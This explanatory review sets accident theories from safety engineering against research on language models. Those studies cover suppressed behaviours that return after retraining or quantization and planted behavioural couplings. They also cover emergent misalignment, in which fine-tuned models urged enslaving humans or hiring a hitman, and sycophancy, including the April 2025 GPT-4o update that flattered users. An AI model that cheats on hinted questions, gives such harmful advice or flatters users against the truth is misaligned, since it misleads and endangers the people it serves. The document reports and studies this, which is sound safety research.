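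According to Perrow, Sagan applied both theories to these incidents and judged high-reliability theory inadequate. The records show that a good public record can hide many close calls. But no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues point out that the same incidents could show either how lucky the organizations were or how well their defences worked. Choosing between these readings would require estimating how many more things had to go wrong in each incident for a weapon to detonate, and how likely each of them was. Those estimates depend as much on the design of the weapons as on the conduct of the people handling them.

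### What "inevitable" leaves open

Perrow's conclusion does not include a rate. Suppose 400 nuclear plants each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a system accident every year. On average, there would be one accident every 25 years. If the chance were one in a billion, the average wait would be 2.5 million years. An accident is "eventually inevitable" at both rates, but only the first rate is a reason to close the plants.

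The conclusion also needs an assumption that the premises do not include, which is that the yearly chance does not keep falling towards zero. If a plant starts with a chance of one in 1,000 and engineers halve it every year, the total chance of an accident is at most 0.2%, no matter how long the plant runs:

1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + … = 1/500

Real improvement may not continue like this. But Perrow writes that nearly all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled became more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants might too. His argument is therefore strongest for a design that doesn't change. Leveson replies that engineers choose the design. Both agree that simpler and looser designs are often less efficient, so much of their disagreement is about whether owners and governments will pay for them.

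The claim that complexity and coupling predict accidents is also difficult to test. Perrow placed whole industries on a chart by judgment, and he admitted that he might have inferred their positions partly from how often they had accidents. Leveson and colleagues object that designs vary within an industry, and that spacecraft, which he classed as tightly coupled, have conservative, loosely coupled designs.

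Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's chart with accident records. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous quarter but have good records, while mining is lower on the chart and has a bad one. The mining example is weaker than it looks, because Perrow predicts only system accidents and says that accidents in mines are mostly preventable component failures. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as dangerous manufacturing that he rated as safe, but his chart puts them in the same quarter as nuclear plants.

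Few accidents clearly belong in Perrow's category, however. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that the Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and *Exxon Valdez* disasters bore out his warnings "perfectly". Perrow says that none of the four was a system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. But if any serious mistake excludes an accident from the category, the theory becomes hard to refute, because a thorough investigation can nearly always find one.

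The turn of the year 2000 was a rare test that did not start from a disaster. Engineers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail together. Many did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. But engineers had spent years preparing, so the result does not show what would have happened without that work.

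### Hindsight and selection

Many accidents look avoidable in hindsight because there were warnings. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, writes that many disasters occurred because organizations ignored earlier incidents or failed to learn from the past. Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before. But the people at the plant had to pick out those warnings from all the others without knowing, as investigators do, which ones mattered.

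If researchers judge an organization's reliability by whether it has had an accident, that judgment cannot explain why the accident did or did not happen. Such judgments can change quickly. Perrow gives the example of a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia, which US safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident there in 1985. Afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. When an American submarine struck a Japanese fishing boat, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2003) commented that the submarine's culture had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

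Selection causes a related problem. Perrow notes that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, but nobody investigates the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Suppose 900 of 1,000 plants have both late maintenance and a confusing display, and ten plants have accidents, nine of them plants with both conditions. Accident reports would make the combination look decisive, but the accident rate is 1% with or without it.

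High-reliability research chooses organizations with good records and looks for what they have in common, but organizations with bad records may have the same habits. Bhopal shows how much the comparison group matters. After the disaster, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly but were not, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses was different.

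Famous cases show how failures that engineers thought they had ruled out can return, but not how often they do. Knight Capital's old trading function is famous because it started running again. Nobody counts the retired functions that never ran again or the interlocks that always worked.

Better data could help show which position is right. Researchers would need a list of comparable systems, including those without accidents, and the number of hours each had run. People who did not know the accident records would rate each system's complexity and coupling from its design documents. Perrow cites a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker that goes partway toward this. It measured both properties and supported his theory.

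To test Perrow's position against Leveson's, researchers could record whether the hazard analysis available before each accident would have found the interaction. The results would support Perrow if accidents that good analysis could not have found continued at a steady rate as designs improved, and Leveson if they became steadily rarer. To test high-reliability theory, researchers would need to compare organizations that use the same equipment but are run differently, and choose them before anyone knows their results.

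Serious accidents are so rare that it could take decades to learn from accident records whether they can be avoided. At one accident in 10,000 plant-years, 400 plants would probably go ten years without one. Near-accidents are more common, but researchers can disagree about what near-accidents mean, as Sagan's records show.

### Applying the theories to AI

Rushby suggests that more autonomous components could reduce complexity and tight coupling, and that whole systems should use AI and machine learning to adapt to unexpected events. But he warns that intelligent components may work against the system's overall purpose, as he thinks the pilots of Air France flight 447 did.

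Some writers on AI safety have looked instead to high-reliability organizations for lessons for companies whose models might be dangerous to run. The strongest reason to doubt that these lessons transfer is that members of those organizations, as La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote, "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and work with relatively stable processes. Leveson and colleagues object that most high-risk industries lack both advantages. Developers of language models lack them to an unusual degree. They choose the training data and methods but cannot tell from the weights how a model will respond to every prompt, and both the models and the methods change quickly.

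Perrow's theory fits the services built around a model better than the model itself. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic had three separate faults that overlapped and were hard to tell apart. Inside a model, training adjusts the weights together, so it is unclear what would count as a separate part or a small failure.

With Leveson's approach, developers can state what a model must never do and build controls to prevent it, without having to list the parts that might fail. But they also need an accurate picture of the model. If they believe that training has removed a behaviour when it has only suppressed it, they may switch off a safeguard too early.

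## Behaviours suppressed by training that return in language models

When a language model does something unwanted, developers usually train it further until the behaviour becomes rare. They cannot find the behaviour and delete it the way Knight Capital could have deleted Power Peg, because a model consists of billions of weights, each of which usually contributes to many different answers. Developers can count how often the behaviour still occurs, but they cannot tell from the count whether the model has lost the ability or whether a later change will bring the behaviour back.

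### What "suppressed" can mean

Three properties of a suppressed behaviour are easy to confuse. *Expression* is how often the model shows the behaviour in ordinary use. *Capacity* is whether the model could still show it under some other conditions. *Durability* is whether the behaviour stays rare after someone changes the model again. In the example of the power press with its selector locked at single stroke, durability depends on who has the key.

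Much of the evidence about capacity comes from *machine unlearning*, in which developers try to make a trained model forget particular texts or facts without retraining it from scratch. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks the possible results from suppressed output, through weakened internal traces, to true removal, and places most common methods at the lowest level. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), explains that true removal often requires changing every weight, which takes a lot of computation and may damage the model's other abilities. Many developers therefore aim only for suppression.

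*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes one way a model can stop giving an answer it still contains. During unlearning, some neurons (small computing units in the network) begin to lower the probability of that answer, while the neurons that originally raised it stay intact.

Making an old output reappear is not enough to show that a network has kept the capacity behind it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a very small network that reports which features are present in its input. After the network is trained to stop reporting feature B, anyone can force the B output to rise, but an output that is always high does not detect B. The researchers count B as recovered only if the output again distinguishes inputs that contain B from inputs that do not. In their network, a small change could achieve this.

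### A model taught to cheat and then taught not to

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured durability with two *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to show a particular fault so that researchers can study it. One of them cheated on multiple-choice questions. The researchers put a hint in front of 80% of 2,000 questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had given the answer as E. The hint always pointed to a wrong option. In the example answers, the reasoning started normally, mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the wrong option.

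The test for cheating used 200 new questions, each asked with and without a hint. The cheating rate is the share of questions for which the model chose the correct answer without the hint but the planted wrong option with it.

They then tried to suppress the cheating by training on 1,000 other hinted questions. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate sound reasoning that ended in the right answer. In *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each question, and the training rewarded the right option and penalized the planted one. The researchers' own method, PEARL, is a variant of GRPO.

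A third standard method, *gradient ascent*, runs training in reverse to make the cheating answers less likely. It left OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a cheating rate of 44.7%. It cut the rate to 0.6% on the smaller Qwen3-4B, but that model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly, so a low cheating rate can mean that the model has stopped working.

To test whether the suppression would last, the researchers trained the suppressed models on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems that did not involve hints. The table gives the cheating rates before and after this training, averaged over three runs for each suppression method.

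| Model | GPT-OSS-20B, before | GPT-OSS-20B, after | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 26.1% | – | 19.8% | – |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | – | 71.9% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

On the larger model, the cheating rate after supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled, although none of the new examples involved cheating. The model answered a little over half of the 200 questions correctly without hints, so the rise was only from about seven questions to about twelve in each run. That is still large compared with the variation between runs, and the rise is probably real. The rate after PEARL also doubled, so PEARL ended with a lower rate largely because it started with one.

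The untouched GPT-OSS-20B, before any training to cheat, already followed misleading hints on 26.1% of the questions. Even after the rise to 11.1%, the trained model's rate was less than half of that. The reasoning examples may have brought back the cheating it had been trained to do, or they may have moved it back towards its original tendency to follow hints. Applying the same suppression and reasoning training to the untouched model would help to distinguish these explanations.

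On Qwen3-4B, the changes were small, at 0.6 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 after PEARL. GRPO had failed on this model, leaving it cheating and also poor at answering the questions without hints. The unrelated training repaired most of that damage.

In a harsher test, the researchers took the models whose cheating had been suppressed and trained them again on the original cheating examples. After 500 examples, GPT-OSS-20B cheated 7.5% of the time if supervised fine-tuning had suppressed the behaviour and 5.8% if PEARL had. After 2,000, the rates were 35.5% and 21.8%. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples. This test shows how well the suppression withstands retraining by someone who has the original data, but it is weak evidence that the old behaviour had survived, because the examples could have taught it afresh.

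### Training from partly misbehaving starting points

PEARL addresses a gap in ordinary reinforcement learning. Once a model mostly behaves well, nearly all the answers it writes during training are good from the first word, so it gets little practice at turning back partway through a bad one. If later training makes bad openings more likely again, the model may continue them.

The method creates this practice artificially:

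1. The researchers collect answers in which the original cheating model followed the hint.
2. They cut each answer off at a random point, so that it might end just after the reasoning mentions the hint.
3. The model being trained receives the question and the fragment, and writes several continuations.
4. Each continuation that reaches the right option scores +1, and each one that reaches the planted option scores −1.
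5. The training makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely. It ignores the fragment itself, so the model does not learn to write bad openings.

The model also answers each question from the beginning, as in ordinary GRPO.

The training compares each score with the others from the same starting point. If *r* is the score of one continuation, and μ and σ are the average and spread of the scores in its group, the strength of the adjustment depends on:

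A = (r − μ) / σ

If one of four continuations recovers (+1) and three do not (−1), the average score is −0.5. The recovery is then 1.5 above average and the others are 0.5 below, which gives the training a clear direction. If all four score +1, the training has no difference to learn from, and PEARL discards the group. Starting from a bad fragment makes mixed results more likely.

He and colleagues tested whether the fragments alone would have been enough by training another model to follow the same kind of fragment with a fixed corrective sentence and a good answer. Its cheating rate rose from 8.4% to 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples, about the same as with plain supervised fine-tuning. Practice at recovering on its own seems to have helped the original model more than training on examples of recovery.

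PEARL generates up to three times as many answers as GRPO during training, which could explain part of its advantage. But PEARL still did better on the second model organism when the researchers had GRPO generate as many answers as PEARL.

### A broad fault that barely returned

For the second organism, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect that earlier researchers had discovered. When someone said they were bored, for instance, it suggested taking expired medicines. Another language model scored 100 answers to each of eight questions and rated 29.5% of the answers as misaligned, meaning clearly contrary to human values.

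No hint triggers this fault, so the researchers could not write examples aimed directly at it. They instead used 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers. The misalignment barely returned when they gave the suppressed models the same unrelated reasoning training as before. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88% (from 29 answers in 800 to seven). Across the four versions that used GRPO or PEARL, the largest increase was 0.13 percentage points (about one answer in 800).

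More surprisingly, when training on the insecure code was repeated, the suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than an untouched model. An untouched GPT-OSS-20B reached a misalignment rate of 13.3% after 2,000 examples and 26.5% after 18,000. The model that had been misaligned and then suppressed by supervised fine-tuning reached only 7.2% and 14.8%. With PEARL after a short round of supervised fine-tuning, the rate stayed below 2%. If the old behaviour had remained intact, the suppressed models should have regained it faster than the untouched model acquired it. The safety examples had apparently added some resistance.

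*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found little sign of suppressed behaviour returning. Its researchers trained models further to improve their abilities, then looked for earlier tendencies that safety training might have covered up. The models generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of safety training, whatever material they had first learned from.

Unrelated training does not reliably undo suppression. In experiments by He and colleagues, it partly brought back a narrow habit in one model, hardly affected the same habit in a smaller model, and left a broad fault suppressed. The experiments covered only two faults and two families of models, which is too few to tell which of these results is typical.

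### Forgotten facts that return

The evidence for recovery is stronger in research on unlearning. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models which had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text, and regained more when that text overlapped more with the unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure, so the texts need not share a subject. This could explain how text without the forgotten facts can still bring them back.

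To tell recovery from new learning, researchers need a reference model, ideally one trained from scratch without the forgotten material and then given the same fine-tuning. Suppose the unlearned model answers 40% of the relevant questions after fine-tuning and the reference model answers 10%. The fine-tuning alone can explain 10%, and the other 30 percentage points suggest that some of the forgotten material survived unlearning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies this comparison to small models of stored facts, and cites work on image classifiers in which the unlearned models recovered and the retrained ones did not. For a large language model, training the reference would take about as much compute as training the original, which unlearning is supposed to avoid.

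### Compression after unlearning

Companies often compress a model before they release it, so that it needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. In *quantization*, they round each weight to one of a small number of values. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that rounding to four bits could undo unlearning. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), they reported that up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge came back.

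The reason is that unlearning usually changes each weight very little. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2, and it still does so if unlearning has moved it to 0.24. *Forgetting That Sticks* estimates that unlearning changes a typical weight in an eight-billion-weight model by about 0.000001, while the steps in a common four-bit format are about 0.00084 wide. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the chance that such a change carries a weight across one is:

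0.000001 / 0.00084 ≈ 0.0012

Only about one weight in 840 rounds differently after unlearning, so the compressed model is almost the same as a compressed copy of the original. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a full step, which may be why some of the unlearning usually survives.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights adds no information about the forgotten text, so any knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights. Compression therefore gives clearer evidence of remaining capacity than further training does.

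Later work has confirmed the effect, but its size varies. On a standard set of news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after four-bit compression. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, knowledge came back after every method of the usual type, but the increase was only 0.06 to 0.07 on the paper's own measure. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods and found that four-bit compression restored forgotten content, while eight-bit compression was harmless. Eight-bit steps are about 16 times finer than four-bit steps, so they preserve more of the small changes made by unlearning.

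One remedy is to make the changes large enough to survive rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) does this by requiring the unlearned model's outputs to differ from the original's by a minimum margin, and reports much less recovery. *KUDA* (2026) alters the model's internal representation of the unwanted knowledge, and reports no consistent recovery at eight or four bits.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also presents its method as robust to compression, but its results are mixed. After four-bit compression, the model's score for forgotten knowledge fell by 5.4 points on a set of books but rose by almost half on news articles, from 19.4 to 28.8.

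Larger changes can also damage knowledge that the model is supposed to keep. Khan and Sohel found no method that combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. Across a wide range of settings, once the unlearning could resist rounding, accuracy collapsed on the material the model should have kept, and further tuning did not prevent this. The successes of QUAIL and KUDA suggest that these goals conflict less with some methods and data, although KUDA's models also lost some general ability at four bits.

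Developers can at least test the compressed model, so that compression doesn't surprise them. Khan and Sohel note that evaluations usually assume a model will run at the precision at which developers tested it. Compressing the model after testing is like testing one control unit for a power press and installing another.

### Parts that compensate for one another

Researchers can disable the part of a network that seems to produce a behaviour instead of training the behaviour away, but other parts may then compensate, an effect called *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with seven billion weights as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one *attention layer*, a stage that passes information between words, with its output for an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the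 right answer. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Some training methods switch off parts of a network at random, which might teach it to compensate for their loss. McGrath and colleagues ruled out this explanation because their model was not trained that way.

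In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined individual *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer, on a much wider range of text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the network overcompensated. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from a routine rescaling step near the output, which amplifies the remaining signals.

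The closest match to dormant code comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of this prediction, and the model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that disabling all three heads changed this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

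Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single parts of an intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. Their method therefore measures the effect of disabling each head both with the main heads working and with them disabled, and looks for heads whose effect grows. It found most of the known backups, but not when they instead disabled other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups' response depends on which heads are missing.

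Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They weakened the signal from a main component gradually instead of removing it at once. If λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 for normal through 0 for absent to −1 for reversed, the contribution of another component to the answer was close to a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Suppose *own* is 0.5 and γ is −1. At full signal, the component contributes −0.5, working against the answer. With the signal gone, it contributes +0.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though an observer who saw only these two points might conclude that a backup had started up. In four language models, 68 of the 81 components researchers tested responded to the main signal in this way. So did seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit, and all seven worked against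 the main signal. The measurements at intermediate strengths support a gradual response, although they do not rule out a slightly curved one.

On either account, removing a behaviour is difficult. Cui, Shen and Yang found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) that disabling the internal features identified with a behaviour can leave it recoverable.

### How far the comparison with dormant code holds

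The comparison works best for compression after unlearning. Somebody compresses the model, a routine change made for an unrelated reason, and material the developers thought they had removed becomes available again. Tests before compression could not reveal this, because the good results depended on a condition that compression removed. Similarly, Knight Capital's old router software was safe only until orders began to set Power Peg's flag.

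Testing works less well for behaviour that occurs only some of the time. Power Peg started whenever a flagged order reached a server with the old code, so one well-chosen test would have exposed it. GPT-OSS-20B cheated on about one in nine eligible questions after the reasoning training, and a short test could easily have missed a rate of one in 100. Developers would need about 300 eligible questions without any cheating to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, by the same rule as for failure-free hours. The claim would apply only to that kind of question and that version of the model.

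Engineers can also search a program for an old function, list everything that calls it and check whether each server still has a copy, but nobody can yet do the equivalent reliably for a behaviour in a language model. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data would avoid some of the difficulty, but a developer who starts with an already trained model cannot do that.

The biggest difference between a network and conventional code is that a network can learn. Code that engineers have deleted from every copy of a program stays gone until somebody reinstalls or rewrites it, but a model that has completely lost a behaviour can acquire it again from new examples. A behaviour that returns after training may therefore have been relearned rather than retained. Later training can also weaken a fault further, as it did when the reasoning examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers, whereas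 nine years of disuse did not weaken Power Peg.

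## Behaviours of language models that change together

In a *behavioural coupling*, training a model to show one behaviour also brings out another, sometimes a form of misbehaviour that nobody had trained it to show or to avoid. The model may never have shown this second behaviour before. In *reactivation*, by contrast, a suppressed behaviour returns after later training or another change. He and colleagues knew which behaviour might return, because they had trained it into the model themselves.

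### Characters with two traits

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created couplings on purpose. They invented three characters, each with two traits. Acaciawl likes owls and acacia trees. Quanquer, an alien, is interested in quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends.

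For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents describing both traits, in formats such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with about the same amount of ordinary web text and trained a second model to predict all of it, as in pretraining. They fine-tuned that model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one trait. For Ducky, the answers explained science in the duck's style and had nothing to do with friendship. They then asked the model ten questions about the other trait, ten times each, and had another model judge the 100 answers.

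The experiment used two models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B. After training on the documents alone, the models showed almost no sign of either trait. After fine-tuning without the documents, they showed only the trained trait. After both steps, the other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character. One of these models, fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck, began urging users to let their friendships drift away. The range was almost the same when two other models judged the answers.

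The effect was also selective. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models already trained on the documents on similar traits that the documents did not describe, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum physics. The linked trait appeared in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning on the trait in the documents. A developer could therefore adapt such a model for several purposes without noticing anything wrong.

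However, the documents made the links unusually explicit. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, which nearly specifies when the model should not show the linked trait. Ducky's instructions contained no such rule, yet the linked trait stayed at 0% after training the model to explain science like a teacher and at 4% after training it to explain science like Mickey Mouse. The explicit rule therefore can't account for all of the selectivity.

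Some behaviours were linked in only one direction. Training a model to love acacia trees brought out the love of owls in every answer, but training a model to discourage friendships never made it talk like a duck. The researchers suggest that the serious tone of the training answers may have discouraged the duck's style.

Even without fine-tuning, using a system prompt to request the first trait brought out the linked trait in 45% to 56% of answers on average, but only in models that had been exposed to the documents.

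### Links through a third trait

Couplings can also chain together, which Hahm and colleagues call *composition*. They tested whether training on trait A would bring out trait C when one set of documents linked A to B and another linked B to C. For Acaciawl, they added 1,000 documents that linked a love of acacia trees to a preference for the South Korean city of Gumi, without mentioning Acaciawl or owls. They used a language model to check the combined collections for all three characters, 8,098 documents in all, and found none that gave A and C to the same character.

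The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, the trained trait** | Loves owls | Is interested in quantum physics | Explains science like a rubber duck |
| **B, the linked trait** | Loves acacia trees | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages friendships |
| **C, linked only to B** | Prefers Gumi | Wants a vast structure built around the star Polaris | Recommends whisky as a present for classmates |
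| **C after training on A** | 100% | 71% | 64% |
| **A after training on B, without the extra documents** | 100% | 97% | 0% |

A reviewer who read the documents one at a time would not find the link between A and C. Sneak circuit analysts had a similar problem when a relay's coil was in one network tree and its contacts were in another. Looking for every possible link is not practical either, because with 1,000 traits there are 999,000 ways to train on one and check for another.

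The researchers prevented the linked trait from appearing by using 1,000 examples of it to make the model unlearn it before the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model still acquired the trained trait, and the linked trait appeared in none of the 100 answers for each character. But they could write those examples only because they already knew what the linked trait was. They also tested just one round of later fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence about how long the suppression would last.

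The models were fairly small, and the experiments covered only three characters. The invented documents were half of the text in the first stage, far more than one character's share of real pretraining data. The ten questions about a trait were sometimes rewordings of a single question, such as what the model's favourite tree is, so 100 answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary pretraining creates similar links.

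### Insecure code and harmful answers

An earlier finding suggests that models can acquire such links without anyone planting them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks…*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer contained only code, with a security flaw that no comment pointed out. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks.

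It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to someone tired of their husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*, and He and colleagues later used it to create the broad fault in their second model organism.

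Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security, which suggested that the intent implied by the examples mattered more than the code. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not volunteer harmful ideas on other subjects, while the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

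*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also reports the effect, after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning also caused misalignment.

The rates depend heavily on the questions. In the original 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, the rate was 20% on the eight selected questions but 6% on a preregistered set of 48. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

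Two results cast doubt on how much the effect depends on malicious training data. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, describes training a model on unusual but non-malicious aesthetic preferences. Of the model's 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) were misaligned, slightly more than the 4.01% that other researchers had reported after training on misaligned code. When rates are this low, some of the misalignment may come from unusual fine-tuning of any kind.

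Wang and colleagues reported that training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, further training could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

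### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model already contains a pattern for a malicious character, and training on bad examples strengthens it. Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a model's internal activity into many *features*, each tending to be active for a particular idea. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a feature they named "toxic persona". They then used *steering*, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracts it while the model writes. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

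In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories might link traits in much the same way as the documents about Ducky, but this kind of search can't show that they created the link.

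*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two accounts of what happens during training. In the *inference* account, bad examples are evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating, and the model then imitates that kind of author on every subject. In the *accumulation* account, the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour, without any inference about an author.

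To look for a pattern that existed before the fine-tuning, Nadaf gave an ordinary model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The difference in internal activity showed how the model represented the speaker. These patterns of difference, from four unrelated subjects, overlapped far more than chance would explain. When Nadaf blocked their common part throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no such effect. Adding the common part to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

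These results suggest that the link exists before fine-tuning, but they come from a single model with 14 billion weights. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have stayed aligned partly because it learned so little. The original difference between insecure code and the same code written for teaching also did not appear in this model. Misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, which does not support the idea that implied intent decides the outcome.

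*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes the internal structures that support a model's earlier alignment. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained and so had no alignment training to erode. Their evidence is limited, though, because the model answered everything with code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where it is harder to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code.

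According to Domingues and colleagues, the explanations make different predictions, but each is based on different data, models and training methods, so researchers can't use the existing results to choose between them.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Training for a desirable trait can also have unwanted effects. *Sycophancy* in a language model means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations warmer while keeping the facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, then tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

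On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France.

Much of that gap is not sycophancy in the strict sense. In one comparison, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher on questions with no false belief or emotion, and 12.1 points higher on questions with both. More than half of the increase therefore occurred even when the user had expressed nothing to agree with.

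The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in itself does not explain the damage. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

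The trained behaviour is harder to separate from the untrained one here than with Ducky. The rewriting instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), called for reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. They also ruled out changing any facts, but a model that learns to validate feelings may also validate beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two other possible sources of the link between warmth and inaccuracy, neither of which the study tested. People often soften the truth to be kind, so the two may occur together in the text that models learn from. Human raters may also have rewarded warm answers over correct ones during earlier training.

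### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

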